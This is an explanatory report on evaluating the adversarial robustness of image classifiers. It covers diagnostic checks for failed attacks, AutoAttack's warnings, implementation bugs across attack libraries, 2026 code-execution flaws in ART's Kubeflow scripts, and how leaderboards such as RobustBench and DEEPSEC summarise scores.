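|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the software can't compute it | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the picture alter the loss a lot | EOT |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned something else | Return the best picture found |
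| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving near the end | More steps or longer ones |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the surrogate but not the defended model | A surrogate and loss that cover the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | A different loss |

Before the attack, the software checks ten pictures for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions, since either problem would waste a full run. Afterwards, it looks for silent successes, incomplete optimisation and transfer failures. For any it finds, the user applies the remedies and repeats the attack on the affected pictures. If the attack still fails and none of the checks has found a problem, the software tries an unconstrained attack on ten pictures.

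The test for unstable predictions compares the loss $L_0$ at the picture with the losses $L_i$ at $s = 100$ random points within a distance of 0.001:

$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right).$$

The alarm goes off if $V$ is at least 0.1. $V$ averaged 0.0006 on an adversarially trained network, 0.41 on Xiao and colleagues' network with abrupt outputs, and 1 on a defence that transforms each picture at random. These results were so far apart that any threshold between 0.1 and 0.3 would have led to the same decisions.

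For incomplete optimisation, write $\hat L^{(i)}$ for the best loss the attack has found by step $i$. After $n$ steps, the software computes how much of the total improvement came in the last $k = 10$:

$$D(x) = \frac{\left|\hat L^{(n)} - \hat L^{(n-k)}\right|}{\max_i \hat L^{(i)} - \min_i \hat L^{(i)}}.$$

The alarm goes off when $D$ reaches 1%. In the two-pixel classifier, 20 steps of 0.001 raise the loss from 0.474 to 0.644 without changing the label. The loss is 0.554 after ten steps, so the last ten produce about 53% of the increase. $D$ is therefore about 0.53, which sets off the alarm. An attack of only ten steps has a $D$ of 1, the maximum, if it makes any progress, because its last ten steps are the whole run.

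An attack that makes no progress can look as if it has converged. Pintor and colleagues measured a $D$ of 0 on a network with zero gradients. A pipeline that implements only the convergence test would miss this failure, so it also needs the check for unavailable gradients.

### Results on published defences

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 pictures each, then repaired the attacks according to the alarms. They also ran Auto-PGD with two losses, cross-entropy and DLR, and the table gives the lower of the two scores.

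| Defence | Alarms on the original attack | Robust accuracy, original attack | Auto-PGD | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| Xiao and colleagues' network | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 12% | 0% |
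| Pang and colleagues' ensemble | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| One part of Hu and colleagues' detector | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression with a reverse sigmoid | Transfer failure | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection, a detector | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 2% | 3% |

The controls were 100-step PGD attacks on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. Neither attack triggered an alarm, and robust accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 48% for the adversarially trained one.

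The two Auto-PGD losses failed on different defences. The distilled network's probabilities are so extreme that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes, so that loss left the network with 99% accuracy, while DLR left it with 0%. Against the part of Hu and colleagues' detector, cross-entropy left 3% accuracy and DLR left 68%. A suite that includes both losses avoids both problems. But both losses gave much too high scores for Xiao and colleagues' network, the random transformations and JPEG compression, though at least one alarm went off in each case.

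These results are encouraging, but six of the seven defences were chosen because other researchers had already shown that their evaluations were wrong. Pintor and colleagues therefore knew roughly what to look for, and they repaired the attacks themselves. Adding steps or changing the stopping rule is easy to automate, but they acknowledge that finding a better loss is not. The software can therefore often detect that an attack has failed without being able to fix it.

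Two alarms still went off after the repairs to the attack on Xiao and colleagues' network. These alarms were correct, because Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the defence's accuracy to 0.16% or less by averaging gradients over 20,000 random changes at each step.

The alarms on six other published models, five of them from the RobustBench leaderboard, are harder to interpret. Even with no limit on how much it could change a picture, Auto-PGD failed on at least two of ten pictures for every model. Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable, which seems too strong for most of the models. An attack that gets stuck when it has no limit can still work well within 8/255, and Yao and colleagues' much wider search barely lowered the scores of five leading RobustBench models.

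The alarm was more informative for the sixth model, which Stutz and colleagues trained to be less confident about altered pictures. The unconstrained attack failed on all ten pictures, and ordinary Auto-PGD left accuracy at 90%. However, Yao and colleagues' search reduced the accuracy of a defence based on the same method to 26.87%. A user who sees this alarm should therefore try other losses before deciding whether to trust the score.

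### AutoAttack's warnings

In September 2021, AutoAttack's developers added automatic checks for models for which the standard suite may be unsuitable or insufficient, according to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms. Pintor and colleagues describe the checks as text warnings about problems such as random outputs and zero gradients. RobustBench also flags a model if its robust accuracy is lower under Square Attack than under the gradient-based attacks.

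A warning doesn't repair the attack, so the user has to read it, work out what is wrong and write a better attack. RobustBench's flag also depends on Square Attack finding adversarial examples within its budget. Pintor and colleagues note that this is difficult and slow, so the flag can miss flawed evaluations. Their own indicators check for problems within the gradient-based attack and don't need a second, gradient-free one.

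The warnings can miss failures against defences that add a "dummy" label. AutoAttack tries to raise any other label's score above the correct one's, and the dummy label is designed to be the easiest to raise. A picture given the dummy label does the defender no harm, but AutoAttack counts it as a success and stops looking for a change that would cause a real mistake. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) argues that this makes AutoAttack severely overestimate the robustness of such defences. A defence can use a dummy label without having random outputs or zero gradients. Square Attack has the same goal as the other attacks, so there is no particular reason to expect it to do better and set off RobustBench's flag.

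### Is a clean run enough?

Many researchers treat AutoAttack as sufficient. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls testing a defence against it "an unwritten rule". *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses it to ensure "a reliable assessment of robustness", so that the study can focus on the network's design.

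For ordinary adversarially trained networks this is reasonable, since wider searches have found little that AutoAttack missed. It is riskier when researchers change how the network computes its output. The 2026 study is about activation functions, the simple non-linear operations between a network's layers. Xiao and colleagues' defence also changes only the activation function, and AutoAttack greatly overestimated its robustness. Smooth activation functions are much less likely to cause this problem, but AutoAttack's general reputation is not evidence that its results will be accurate for a new activation function.

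Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any attack, it is possible to build a defence that stops it but is still not robust. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and it only partly broke two that they broke completely. It could not test many of the other nine, such as the detectors.

The same argument applies to diagnostic checks. Suppose a developer runs all six indicators on every version of a defence and keeps changing the design until no alarm goes off. Some changes will fix the attack, but others may only move the fault to a place the indicators don't cover. The developer can't tell from the alarms which has happened and so, without intending to deceive anyone, can end up with a fragile model that passes every check.

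Yin and colleagues' detectors suggest where such a fault could be. Their original attack had usable gradients, ran on the full defence and used a loss that was nearly right. With no limit on how much it could change the image, it could plausibly have turned a cat into a convincing horse, which both the classifier and the horse detector would accept. All six indicators might therefore have missed the problem, even though a better loss cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. The unconstrained test can catch a loss that never leads to a successful attack, but not one that uses a small perturbation budget inefficiently.

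Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". They say that useless defences could pass every item, and that some of the strongest defences, including Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, don't pass them all. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which can rule out known bugs but can't prove that a program has none.

Researchers who wanted to expose AutoAttack's weaknesses built a randomised ensemble of adversarially trained networks that kept about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the full suite at 8/255, but only 18% under an adaptive attack. AutoAttack's warning about random outputs should at least apply to that model. RobustBench's maintainers invite outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks because they expect some new defences to become overadapted to AutoAttack. They especially want results for models that AutoAttack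 has flagged, but a defence tuned until the warnings stop will not be flagged.

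## What goes wrong in the evaluation software itself?

Even a well-chosen attack can fail because of a bug in the program that runs it. Pintor and colleagues found a bug in four libraries that can make their PGD code discard adversarial examples it has already generated. More broadly, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that libraries often rewrite published attacks without checking them against the original code, so the attack called "Auto-PGD" can differ in strength from one library to another.

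### The same attack in different libraries

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks. They took the code from six libraries, including ART, AdvLib and TorchAttacks, and from the attacks' inventors. They ran every implementation on five CIFAR-10 models and 35 of them on four ImageNet models, nearly always with the default settings. (They report 815 experiments, but the runs they describe add up to 650.)

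AttackBench limits each attack to 2,000 passes through the model per picture, counting forward and backward passes separately. It tracks them with a wrapper around the model. Once an attack has used up its passes, the wrapper returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack's code keeps running but makes no progress. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example the attack has tried. This makes the comparison between search methods fairer, but it hides the bug that Pintor and colleagues found, because AttackBench credits the attack with examples that its own code would have thrown away.

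The benchmark's measure, *optimality*, compares each attack with the pooled results of all of them. Plot robust accuracy against the limit $\epsilon$, and let $A$ be the area under the curve from 0 to $\epsilon_0$, the smallest limit at which the pooled attacks break every picture. If $\rho$ is the accuracy on unaltered pictures, then

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A_{\text{pool}}}.$$

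Suppose a model labels three pictures correctly, and the smallest successful changes that any attack has found are 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255. In units of 1/255, $\epsilon_0$ is 6 and the pool's area is 4. An attack that needs changes of 3, 4 and 8 has an area of 4.33, so its optimality is $(6 - 4.33)/(6 - 4)$, or about 83%. An attack that never succeeds scores 0%. A score of 100% means only that no other attack in the pool did better.

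On CIFAR-10 under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, the targeted version of Auto-PGD came first with an average of 97.6%, just ahead of the untargeted version with 97.5%. AutoAttack uses both. But ART's implementation of untargeted Auto-PGD scored 77.5%, which put it among the five worst entries. The gap was much wider on the most robust of the five models, an adversarially trained network:

| Auto-PGD from | Forward passes | Backward passes | Pictures broken at any size of change | Optimality |
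|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 1,000 | 990 | 100% | 98.7% |
| The inventors | 935 | 915 | 100% | 98.4% |
| ART | 1,243 | 611 | 88.8% | 63.5% |
| TorchAttacks | 1 | 0 | 7.6% | 63.2% |

The TorchAttacks version never computed a gradient. The 7.6% are presumably pictures that the model had already mislabelled. Yet when Cinà and colleagues ran the attacks on one picture at a time instead of in batches of 128, the TorchAttacks version tied for first place. They don't explain the difference. The optimality of 63.2% is also odd, because an attack that does nothing should score 0. The benchmark may be calculating optimality incorrectly, so the pass counts and success rates are more reliable for attacks that fail on many pictures.

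Some of the gaps come from default settings. Under an $\ell_1$ limit, which caps the sum of all the pixel changes, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9% and ART's version about 26%. Cinà and colleagues attribute this to ART's five random starts per run, where the original makes one. AttackBench runs Auto-PGD at up to ten values of $\epsilon$ to find the smallest that works, and ART's version uses up its passes before it reaches the smaller ones. If a user tests a single $\epsilon$ without a cap on passes, the extra starts would slow the test but not necessarily make the result less accurate. The two programs may also differ in other ways, since the original is designed for $\ell_1$ limits and ART's is listed as ordinary Auto-PGD.

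On ImageNet under $\ell_\infty$, AdvLib's version of Auto-PGD scored 97%, while the original code scored only 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default and the original uses cross-entropy. Neither default is a bug, but a paper that reports only "Auto-PGD with default settings" omits the choice of loss, which may make this much difference.

No library was best on every model. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, AdvLib's PGD scored 96.9% and ART's scored 77.4%. On the adversarially trained network in the table, ART's scored 96.8% and AdvLib's scored 95.9%. Comparing the two libraries on one model could easily mislead an evaluator about how they compare on another.

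Cinà and colleagues also found code that crashes. One attack's original program crashes if the model still classifies any image in the batch correctly after the first stage. Another attack, in the library Foolbox, crashes because it reads past the end of a list. These faults waste time, but they are less dangerous than the TorchAttacks fault because a user can't mistake a crash for a robust model.

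### Connecting the model to the attack

A user can also get a wrong score from correct attack code by passing it the wrong inputs or the wrong version of the model. These mistakes often produce no error message.

**Input range.** Some programs store pixel values from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255. If the pictures use 0–255 but the user enters the limit on pixel changes as 8/255, the attack can change each pixel by only 0.03 out of 255, and the model keeps nearly all its accuracy. If the pictures use 0–1 and the user enters 8, the attack can replace the whole picture, and robust accuracy falls to zero. Attacks also clip pixel values to the permitted range. Clipping a 0–255 picture to 0–1 turns it almost black, and a program that checks only the label may count the result as an adversarial example.

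**Inputs may be normalised twice.** Many models subtract an average from each pixel value and divide by a typical spread, say 0.5 and 0.25. A value of 0.6 then becomes 0.4. If both the model and the evaluation software do this, 0.4 becomes −0.4, so a fairly bright pixel reaches the network as a dark one. A permitted change of 0.03 also grows to 0.48 instead of 0.12. Both effects tend to make the model look weaker than it is.

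Users sometimes forget to switch the model from training mode to evaluation mode. In training mode, dropout switches off random parts of the network, and batch normalisation rescales each picture using the other pictures in its batch instead of stored averages. This usually lowers the model's accuracy, but it also makes the gradients noisier, which can weaken the attack, so the measured robust accuracy may be too low or too high. In PyTorch, each forward pass in training mode also updates the stored averages, so a long attack changes the model being tested.

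**The dataset and the model may number their labels differently.** If the dataset numbers cats 3 and dogs 5, while the model numbers cats 5 and dogs 3, the mismatch affects a fifth of the pictures when there are ten equally common labels. A model with 90% accuracy and 50% robust accuracy would appear to have about 72% and 40%, because the software counts nearly all the cats and dogs as errors before running any attack.

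**Reduced precision.** Running a network in 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic saves time and memory. But 16-bit numbers just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so a probability of 0.9998 for the correct label rounds to exactly 1, and that label's term in the cross-entropy gradient becomes zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens only when the probability is above about 0.99999997. Scores too moderate to mask a model's gradients in 32-bit arithmetic can therefore mask them in 16-bit, at least if the software also computes the softmax in 16-bit.

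The simplest check is to compare the model's accuracy on unaltered images with the figure its developer reported. This usually exposes doubled normalisation, a model left in training mode, and swapped labels. It doesn't expose a perturbation limit entered on the wrong scale or gradients lost to rounding, the two mistakes that most reliably make a model look more robust than it is.

The library itself can have similar bugs. In version 1.4.3 of ART, IBM Research fixed a data loader that returned the first batch every time. An evaluation that used it to draw 100 batches of 100 pictures would have tested the same 100 pictures 100 times. The score would have looked normal, but at 50% robust accuracy its standard error would have been 5 percentage points instead of 0.5. Version 1.15.2 fixed object detector wrappers that altered the original picture in memory. Any program that later measured an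 attack's changes against the altered picture could have got the wrong distance.

### Code hidden in settings and model files

ART includes scripts for Kubeflow, a system that runs machine learning jobs automatically on a cluster of computers. Three security flaws in these scripts became public on 12 May 2026. They affect ART versions up to 1.20.1, and each lets text or data from someone else run as code on the evaluator's machine.

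| Flaw | What can run as code |
|---|---|
| CVE-2026-31228 | The text that names the loss function and the optimiser |
| CVE-2026-31229 | The file that holds the model's weights |
| CVE-2026-31230 | The text that gives the range of pixel values and the picture's dimensions |

Two of the flaws come from Python's `eval()` function, which runs any text it receives as code. The scripts use it to read settings, according to *CVE-2026-31228 Detail* (2026) in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and Debian's *CVE-2026-31230*. Anyone who can edit those settings can insert their own commands.

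An attacker can exploit the flaw in model loading without access to the settings, by putting a malicious file where the pipeline looks for its model. PyTorch's traditional file format can contain instructions that Python carries out when it opens the file. PyTorch has an option that accepts only weights, but ART's script doesn't use it, as NVD's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026) explains.

Sources disagree about how severe the flaws are. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* rates all three 9.8 out of 10, or critical. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31230* rates that flaw 8.8, or "Important", assuming the attacker already has a low level of access. Red Hat, a software company, includes ART in its OpenShift AI product.

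By the summer of 2026 there was still no fixed release to upgrade to. Version 1.20.1 was the latest in June, and Red Hat's *Bug 2476634 (CVE-2026-31230)* (2026) was still marked as new on 5 July, with no fixed version listed. Red Hat advised letting only trusted users create or change pipelines. That helps with the settings, but much less with the model file, because outside evaluators have to load models from people they have no particular reason to trust.

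A developer who wants a high score may also have a motive to submit a file that changes the evaluator's results. If the evaluator tests models for several companies, the same machine may have access to all of them. Users who call ART's attacks from their own programs and never run the Kubeflow scripts avoid these three flaws, but opening an untrusted PyTorch file without the weights-only option is just as dangerous in those programs. Judging by its name, the script in CVE-2026-31230 attacks with single-step FGSM, so a high score from it would be weak evidence of robustness even on a secure machine.

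### Results that depend on old software

Armory, the testbed built on ART, shows how quickly this software becomes outdated. The copy of its front page in ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed* opens with a deprecation notice, which says that the original code is only for participants in DARPA's GARD programme and that everyone else should use a successor called armory-library. When that copy was made, nobody had changed the original code for more than two years.

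Armory accepts any version of most of the packages it requires, so a fresh installation may combine its old code with much newer packages that nobody has tested it with. The Docker containers reduce this problem, but only as long as somebody keeps the images.

A new version of a library can also remove code that an old result depends on. According to NewReleases, ART 1.20.0 removed support for two old frameworks, along with the attacks that existed only for them. Anyone repeating an evaluation that relied on the removed code has to install an older ART, with its old bugs, or rewrite the defence for another framework. The rewritten defence may behave differently, so a different score could come from either the attack or the rewrite.

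Many people still use older versions of IBM Research's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). Version 1.20.1 accounted for only 63% of downloads over one quarter of 2026. Some downloads come from automated systems, but two papers from the same month that report using "ART" may well have run different code.

### Checking and containing the software

The best test of an evaluation program is a model whose weakness is already known. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network should lose nearly all its accuracy to PGD at 8/255, and if it doesn't, the program is broken. This test would expose the TorchAttacks fault and a perturbation limit that is 255 times too small. An evaluator should also run an adversarially trained network with a published score, because the ordinary network will fail under both a correct attack and one that is allowed to change the input too much. A third useful test is the two-pixel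 classifier with its scores multiplied by 1,000. PGD should fail on it, and the software should warn that the gradient is zero.

These tests have to use the same batch size, precision and library versions as the real evaluation. A test on single images would have missed the TorchAttacks bug that appeared in batches of 128. Counting forward and backward passes, as AttackBench does, also helps, since a gradient attack that makes no backward passes can't have worked.

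Running the same attack from a second library gives a further check, provided the evaluator explicitly sets the loss, steps, step size and number of restarts in both. If one library breaks many pictures that the other doesn't, at least one has a problem. Agreement is weaker evidence, because library developers copy code from each other. On the adversarially trained network, the TorchAttacks version of FAB made exactly as many passes as the inventors' version and got the same optimality, so the two probably share code and would share its bugs. The evaluator can also pool the adversarial examples from both libraries after checking them on the original model.

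Installing the exact software versions that the original evaluation used, known as pinning, makes a result repeatable but also preserves every bug and security flaw in those versions. An evaluator who pins ART 1.20.1 to reproduce an old score keeps all three of the 2026 flaws, so pinned software needs isolation more than current software does.

A container helps, but Armory's containers were built mainly for repeatability. They share the user's working directory with the software inside so that the user can edit code and collect results, which means a malicious model could tamper with those files. For an untrusted model, the evaluator should use a container or virtual machine with no network connection, no passwords and nothing belonging to another client, and destroy it after the run. Loading the weights in a format that can hold only numbers removes the most direct route for an attack.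 But the developer's code for the network still has to run, and it could falsify the results from inside the container. An evaluator who can't rule this out should read the code or rebuild the network from its description, then load only the weights.

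## What should the summary report, and what does a single score hide?

Even when the attacks and the software work properly, "robust accuracy 55%" leaves out most of what a reader needs. The model in the first section labelled 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly, and the attacks made it mislabel 350 of those. A summary could report the attack success rate as 39% (350 of 900), 35% (350 of 1,000) or, if it also counts the 100 pictures that the model mislabelled before any attack, 45% (450 of 1,000). A summary needs the counts as well as the percentages because all three rates describe the same run.

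### The contents of a summary

The table gives a fuller summary for that model, using invented details, and compares it with two existing designs. One is the summary that IBM's proposed pipeline would produce, as described by Sinn and colleagues. The other is Armory's list of measurements for its image classification scenario.

| Item | Example | IBM's summary | Armory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | White-box, any wrong label, each pixel by at most 8/255 | Not listed | In the scenario and configuration file |
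| Accuracy on unaltered pictures | 900 of 1,000 | Not listed | Overall and by class |
| Robust accuracy | 550 of 1,000 | A robustness score | Overall and by class |
| Result of each attack alone | Auto-PGD leaves 565, Square Attack 700 | Not listed | For the configured attack |
| Attack budget | 100 steps, 5,000 queries | The iterations of the evaluation | Computing cost of attack and defence |
| Each adversarial example | Picture 17: Auto-PGD, largest change 8/255 | Its origin | The size of the change |
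| Failed diagnostics | Loss still rising on 40 pictures | Remaining issues | Not listed |
| Untested threats | Rotation, printed patches, poisoned training data | Not listed | Not listed |

The summary should report the size of each change because an attack can exceed its limit without anyone noticing. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* reports that the faulty early version of Zhang and colleagues' attack allowed changes of up to 160/255, 20 times the limit. Showing that figure beside the score would have revealed the error.

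IBM's list of remaining issues is the best part of its design. If somebody fixed the listed problems, such as masked gradients, by hand, the attack might succeed more often, so readers can tell from the list that the score is probably too high. But the summary also ranks the model against every earlier evaluation, and nothing in the application makes the rank depend on those issues, so a model could come first even if the software couldn't unmask its gradients.

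Armory users can record more than the standard measurements by placing a probe in the model's code and connecting it to a meter, which computes a metric from the data the probe captures. They could use this to count the images with a zero gradient, for example, but Armory doesn't do so by default.

### Averages and worst cases

A developer who reports accuracy averaged over attacks can improve the score by adding bad attacks. Suppose one attack breaks the first 500 of 1,000 correctly classified pictures and another breaks the other 500. Each attack leaves 50% accuracy, so the average is 50%. Adding a third attack that never works raises the average to 67%. AutoAttack uses the worst case per example, which counts a picture as correct only if every attack fails on it. An attacker who runs the first two attacks breaks every picture, so the worst-case score is 0% with or without the third.

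Averaging can also put models in the wrong order:

| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Average | Worst case per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 90% | 10% | 63% | 0% to 10% |
| Model 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% to 50% |

Model 1 has the higher average accuracy, although a single attack succeeds on 90% of its pictures. The worst-case accuracy is a range because the accuracies alone don't show whether the attacks succeeded on the same pictures. Model 2's worst-case accuracy is 50% if they did, but may be as low as zero if they succeeded on different ones. If a pipeline saves only one accuracy per attack, the exact worst-case accuracy can't be calculated later.

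An average makes sense when no attacker is choosing the worst input. For this reason, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) averages accuracy over different kinds and severities of image corruption that might occur naturally.

### The DEEPSEC dispute

DEEPSEC, a platform that Ling and colleagues published in 2019, compared many attacks and defences through one interface. It computed adversarial examples on an undefended model and then tested the defended models on them. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, objected that this measures only whether attacks transfer, although Ling and colleagues claimed to measure white-box robustness.

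Carlini also objected to the averages. On CIFAR-10, DEEPSEC gave its highest "average security" to a weak form of adversarial training, even though earlier attacks had shown that Mądry and colleagues' version was more robust. Some averages also covered several threat models, which doesn't match how any real attacker would behave. He worked out that a score of 60% would then describe an attacker who picks a threat model at random (50% $\ell_\infty$, 45% $\ell_2$ and 5% $\ell_0$, which limits how many pixels change), picks a random attack for that threat model, and fails 60% of the time.

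In DEEPSEC, the weaker of two attacks had the higher success rate against an adversarially trained model because the two rates had different denominators. DEEPSEC replayed only the pictures that had fooled the undefended model. LLC, which takes one step towards the label the model rates least likely, had 134 of these, and 39% of them (about 52) fooled the adversarially trained model. ILLC, its stronger, many-step version, had 1,000, and 16.3% of them (163) did.

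Carlini found faults in all four attacks and the one defence that he checked in DEEPSEC. For handwritten digits with a perturbation limit of 0.3, DEEPSEC reported a 30.4% success rate for FGSM, but his own version reached 66% on the same model. DEEPSEC had also trained its copy of Mądry and colleagues' defence on a smaller network and for 20 passes through the data instead of 83.

Replying in the project's GitHub thread *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (Carlini, 2019), the DEEPSEC team agreed that security is a worst-case guarantee but said that people also care about "relative or statistical security". They argued that most people consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP, although neither is safe from every attack. They added that Mądry and colleagues' defence is more secure only within the limit it was trained for. Carlini answered that defences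 can be compared by their worst-case accuracy, which is about 45% for Mądry and colleagues' model and 9% for PixelDefend.

In *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (Carlini, 2019), the team said their paper explicitly assumed an attacker who knows the model but not the defences. They also argued that adaptive attacks depend on the attacker's skill, so nobody can prove that a given one is the best. Carlini wanted the paper's abstract and conclusions to state this limit too. A conference speaker had already quoted the paper as evidence that existing defences work in the white-box setting.

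The team is right about adaptive attacks, but that only makes every measured score an upper bound on robustness. Replaying old examples makes the bound looser. The Windows comparison would justify an average weighted by how often users face each attack, but DEEPSEC's average was weighted by how many attacks of each type the platform happened to include.

Carlini advised against using DEEPSEC to evaluate defences until someone had confirmed that the rest of the code was correct. As of August 2024, the code had last changed in May 2019, according to Ecosyste.ms' *DEEPSEC*.

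### RobustBench

RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues run, avoids several of these problems by restricting what it accepts. A model must satisfy three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.
- It makes no random choices when classifying a picture.
- It doesn't run an optimisation loop for each picture, as Defense-GAN does.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules often just make gradient-based attacks harder, and that no standard evaluation works reliably on all of them. They acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard and offer to lift them if someone develops a reliable test.

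*Adversarial Robustness on CIFAR-10*, an archived ranking from the site Papers With Code, shows what can happen without such rules. The top two networks make random choices and have AutoAttack scores of 82.6% and 81.22%, while the next entry has 68.06%. The high scores may be partly real, but AutoAttack is less reliable on random models, and the ranking lists these models beside deterministic ones as though their scores were comparable.

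To enter RobustBench, a developer must have a public paper and share the model's weights with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers can temporarily list a model without its weights, but they mark the result as unverified. RobustBench has a separate leaderboard for each perturbation limit: 8/255 under $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 under $\ell_2$ for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 under $\ell_\infty$ for ImageNet.

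Every RobustBench entry has two robustness scores: AutoAttack's, and the "best known" robust accuracy, which accounts for any stronger attack that the maintainers or outsiders have run. RobustBench also flags a model when Square Attack beats the gradient-based attacks by more than 0.2 points. Croce and colleagues added the flag because of Xiao and colleagues' network, whose accuracy fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% when they ran Square Attack with 30 restarts.

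In a copy of the leaderboard from April 2026, RobustBench gives these scores for the top two CIFAR-10 models at 8/255:

| Place | Model | Unaltered pictures | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adversarially trained network, using 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

MeanSparse is an operation added to a trained network to remove small variations in its internal values. It appeared to improve robustness by 1.57 points under AutoAttack, but under Auto-PGD with BPDA the modified network scored slightly below the original. *VanillaBench*'s figure of 75.28%, quoted in the first section, matches the AutoAttack column, so the result from the stronger attack seems to have been lost when someone copied the score.

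The leading network dates from 2024. The highest score on RobustBench has risen by about eight points since the end of 2020, when it was 65.87%. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed the last change to the project's code as 31 March 2025.

### How much of a difference is chance?

A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same size would give a slightly different score. If a model has robust accuracy $p$ on $n$ pictures, the usual 95% interval is

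$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a score of 55%, the 95% confidence interval is 3.1 points either way with 1,000 pictures and 1.0 point with 10,000. For MeanSparse's AutoAttack score of 75.28% on 10,000 pictures, the interval runs from about 74.4% to 76.1%. A better attack gave 73.10% on the same pictures, which is below that interval. The interval covers only the chance variation from which pictures are in the test set. It doesn't allow for a weak attack, so it shouldn't be presented as a range for the model's true robustness.

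When two models are tested on the same pictures, the evaluator can compare them more precisely by counting the pictures on which only one model withstands the attack. If only the first model does so on $b$ pictures and only the second on $c$, chance alone produces a gap between $b$ and $c$ of up to about $1.96\sqrt{b+c}$ 95% of the time. In Angioni and colleagues' experiment with model updates, only the new model withstood the attack on 144 pictures, and only the old one on 126. Chance could account for a gap of 32, so the new model's lead of 18 is no evidence that it was better.

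The top two models on RobustBench differ by 0.61 percentage points, or 61 of the 10,000 test pictures. That gap is larger than chance would explain if the models disagree on fewer than about 970 pictures. They probably agree on most, because one is a modified copy of the other. The leaderboard doesn't publish the number of disagreements alongside the scores, and a reader can't work it out from the two percentages.

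Lower down the leaderboard, the gaps can be much smaller. At the end of 2020, the models ranked 15th to 18th scored 53.57%, 53.51%, 53.42% and 53.34%, a spread of 23 pictures. The 15th and 18th models had been tested at a limit of 0.031, about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. Attacks at that limit lowered the 15th model's accuracy by 35 points. If accuracy fell steadily as the limit increased, testing at 8/255 would have lowered it by about another 0.4 points, enough to put the model below both the 16th and 17th. The leaderboard noted the different limit under the model's name but didn't adjust the order.

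Small differences in image preprocessing can also change how models rank. In May 2022, RobustBench removed an unnecessary resizing and cropping step from its test on corrupted ImageNet images, and the top two models swapped places.

The success rates of some attacks also vary from run to run. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version of FGSM 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If each run used 1,000 images, the choice of images alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. The DEEPSEC paper gave no error bars, so readers could not tell which differences between its reported scores were larger than this variation.

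### Curves, classes and several threat models

A robustness curve gives the robust accuracy at every limit $\epsilon$ instead of just one. Take two invented models:

| Limit | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 94% | 80% | 61% | 30% |
| Model B | 85% | 76% | 66% | 47% |

A leaderboard at 2/255 would put A first, and one at 8/255 would put B first. Someone who expects small changes to the input has good reason to prefer A. A curve also shows how a model performs beyond its training limit, which addresses DEEPSEC's complaint about models that are robust only within that limit.

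Curves also help to find faulty attacks, so Sinn and colleagues suggest plotting the attacker's success against the permitted change. A larger limit can't make an attacker weaker, but in one DEEPSEC table the attack on a digit classifier succeeded less often at a limit of 0.6 than at 0.2, a problem that neither result would have revealed alone.

A pipeline usually can't draw the curve from existing adversarial examples, because PGD tends to use the whole permitted change. The evaluator has to repeat the attack at several limits or use a suite like Scionis and colleagues', which covers all the limits in one run.

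The summary should also report separate figures for each kind of change to the pictures. Suppose 60% of pictures survive an $\ell_\infty$ attack and 70% survive an $\ell_2$ attack. The share that survives both could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, and finding the exact figure requires the results for each picture. The average, 65%, is higher than any possible value. Croce and colleagues mention tests that combine several limits only as a possible extension of RobustBench.

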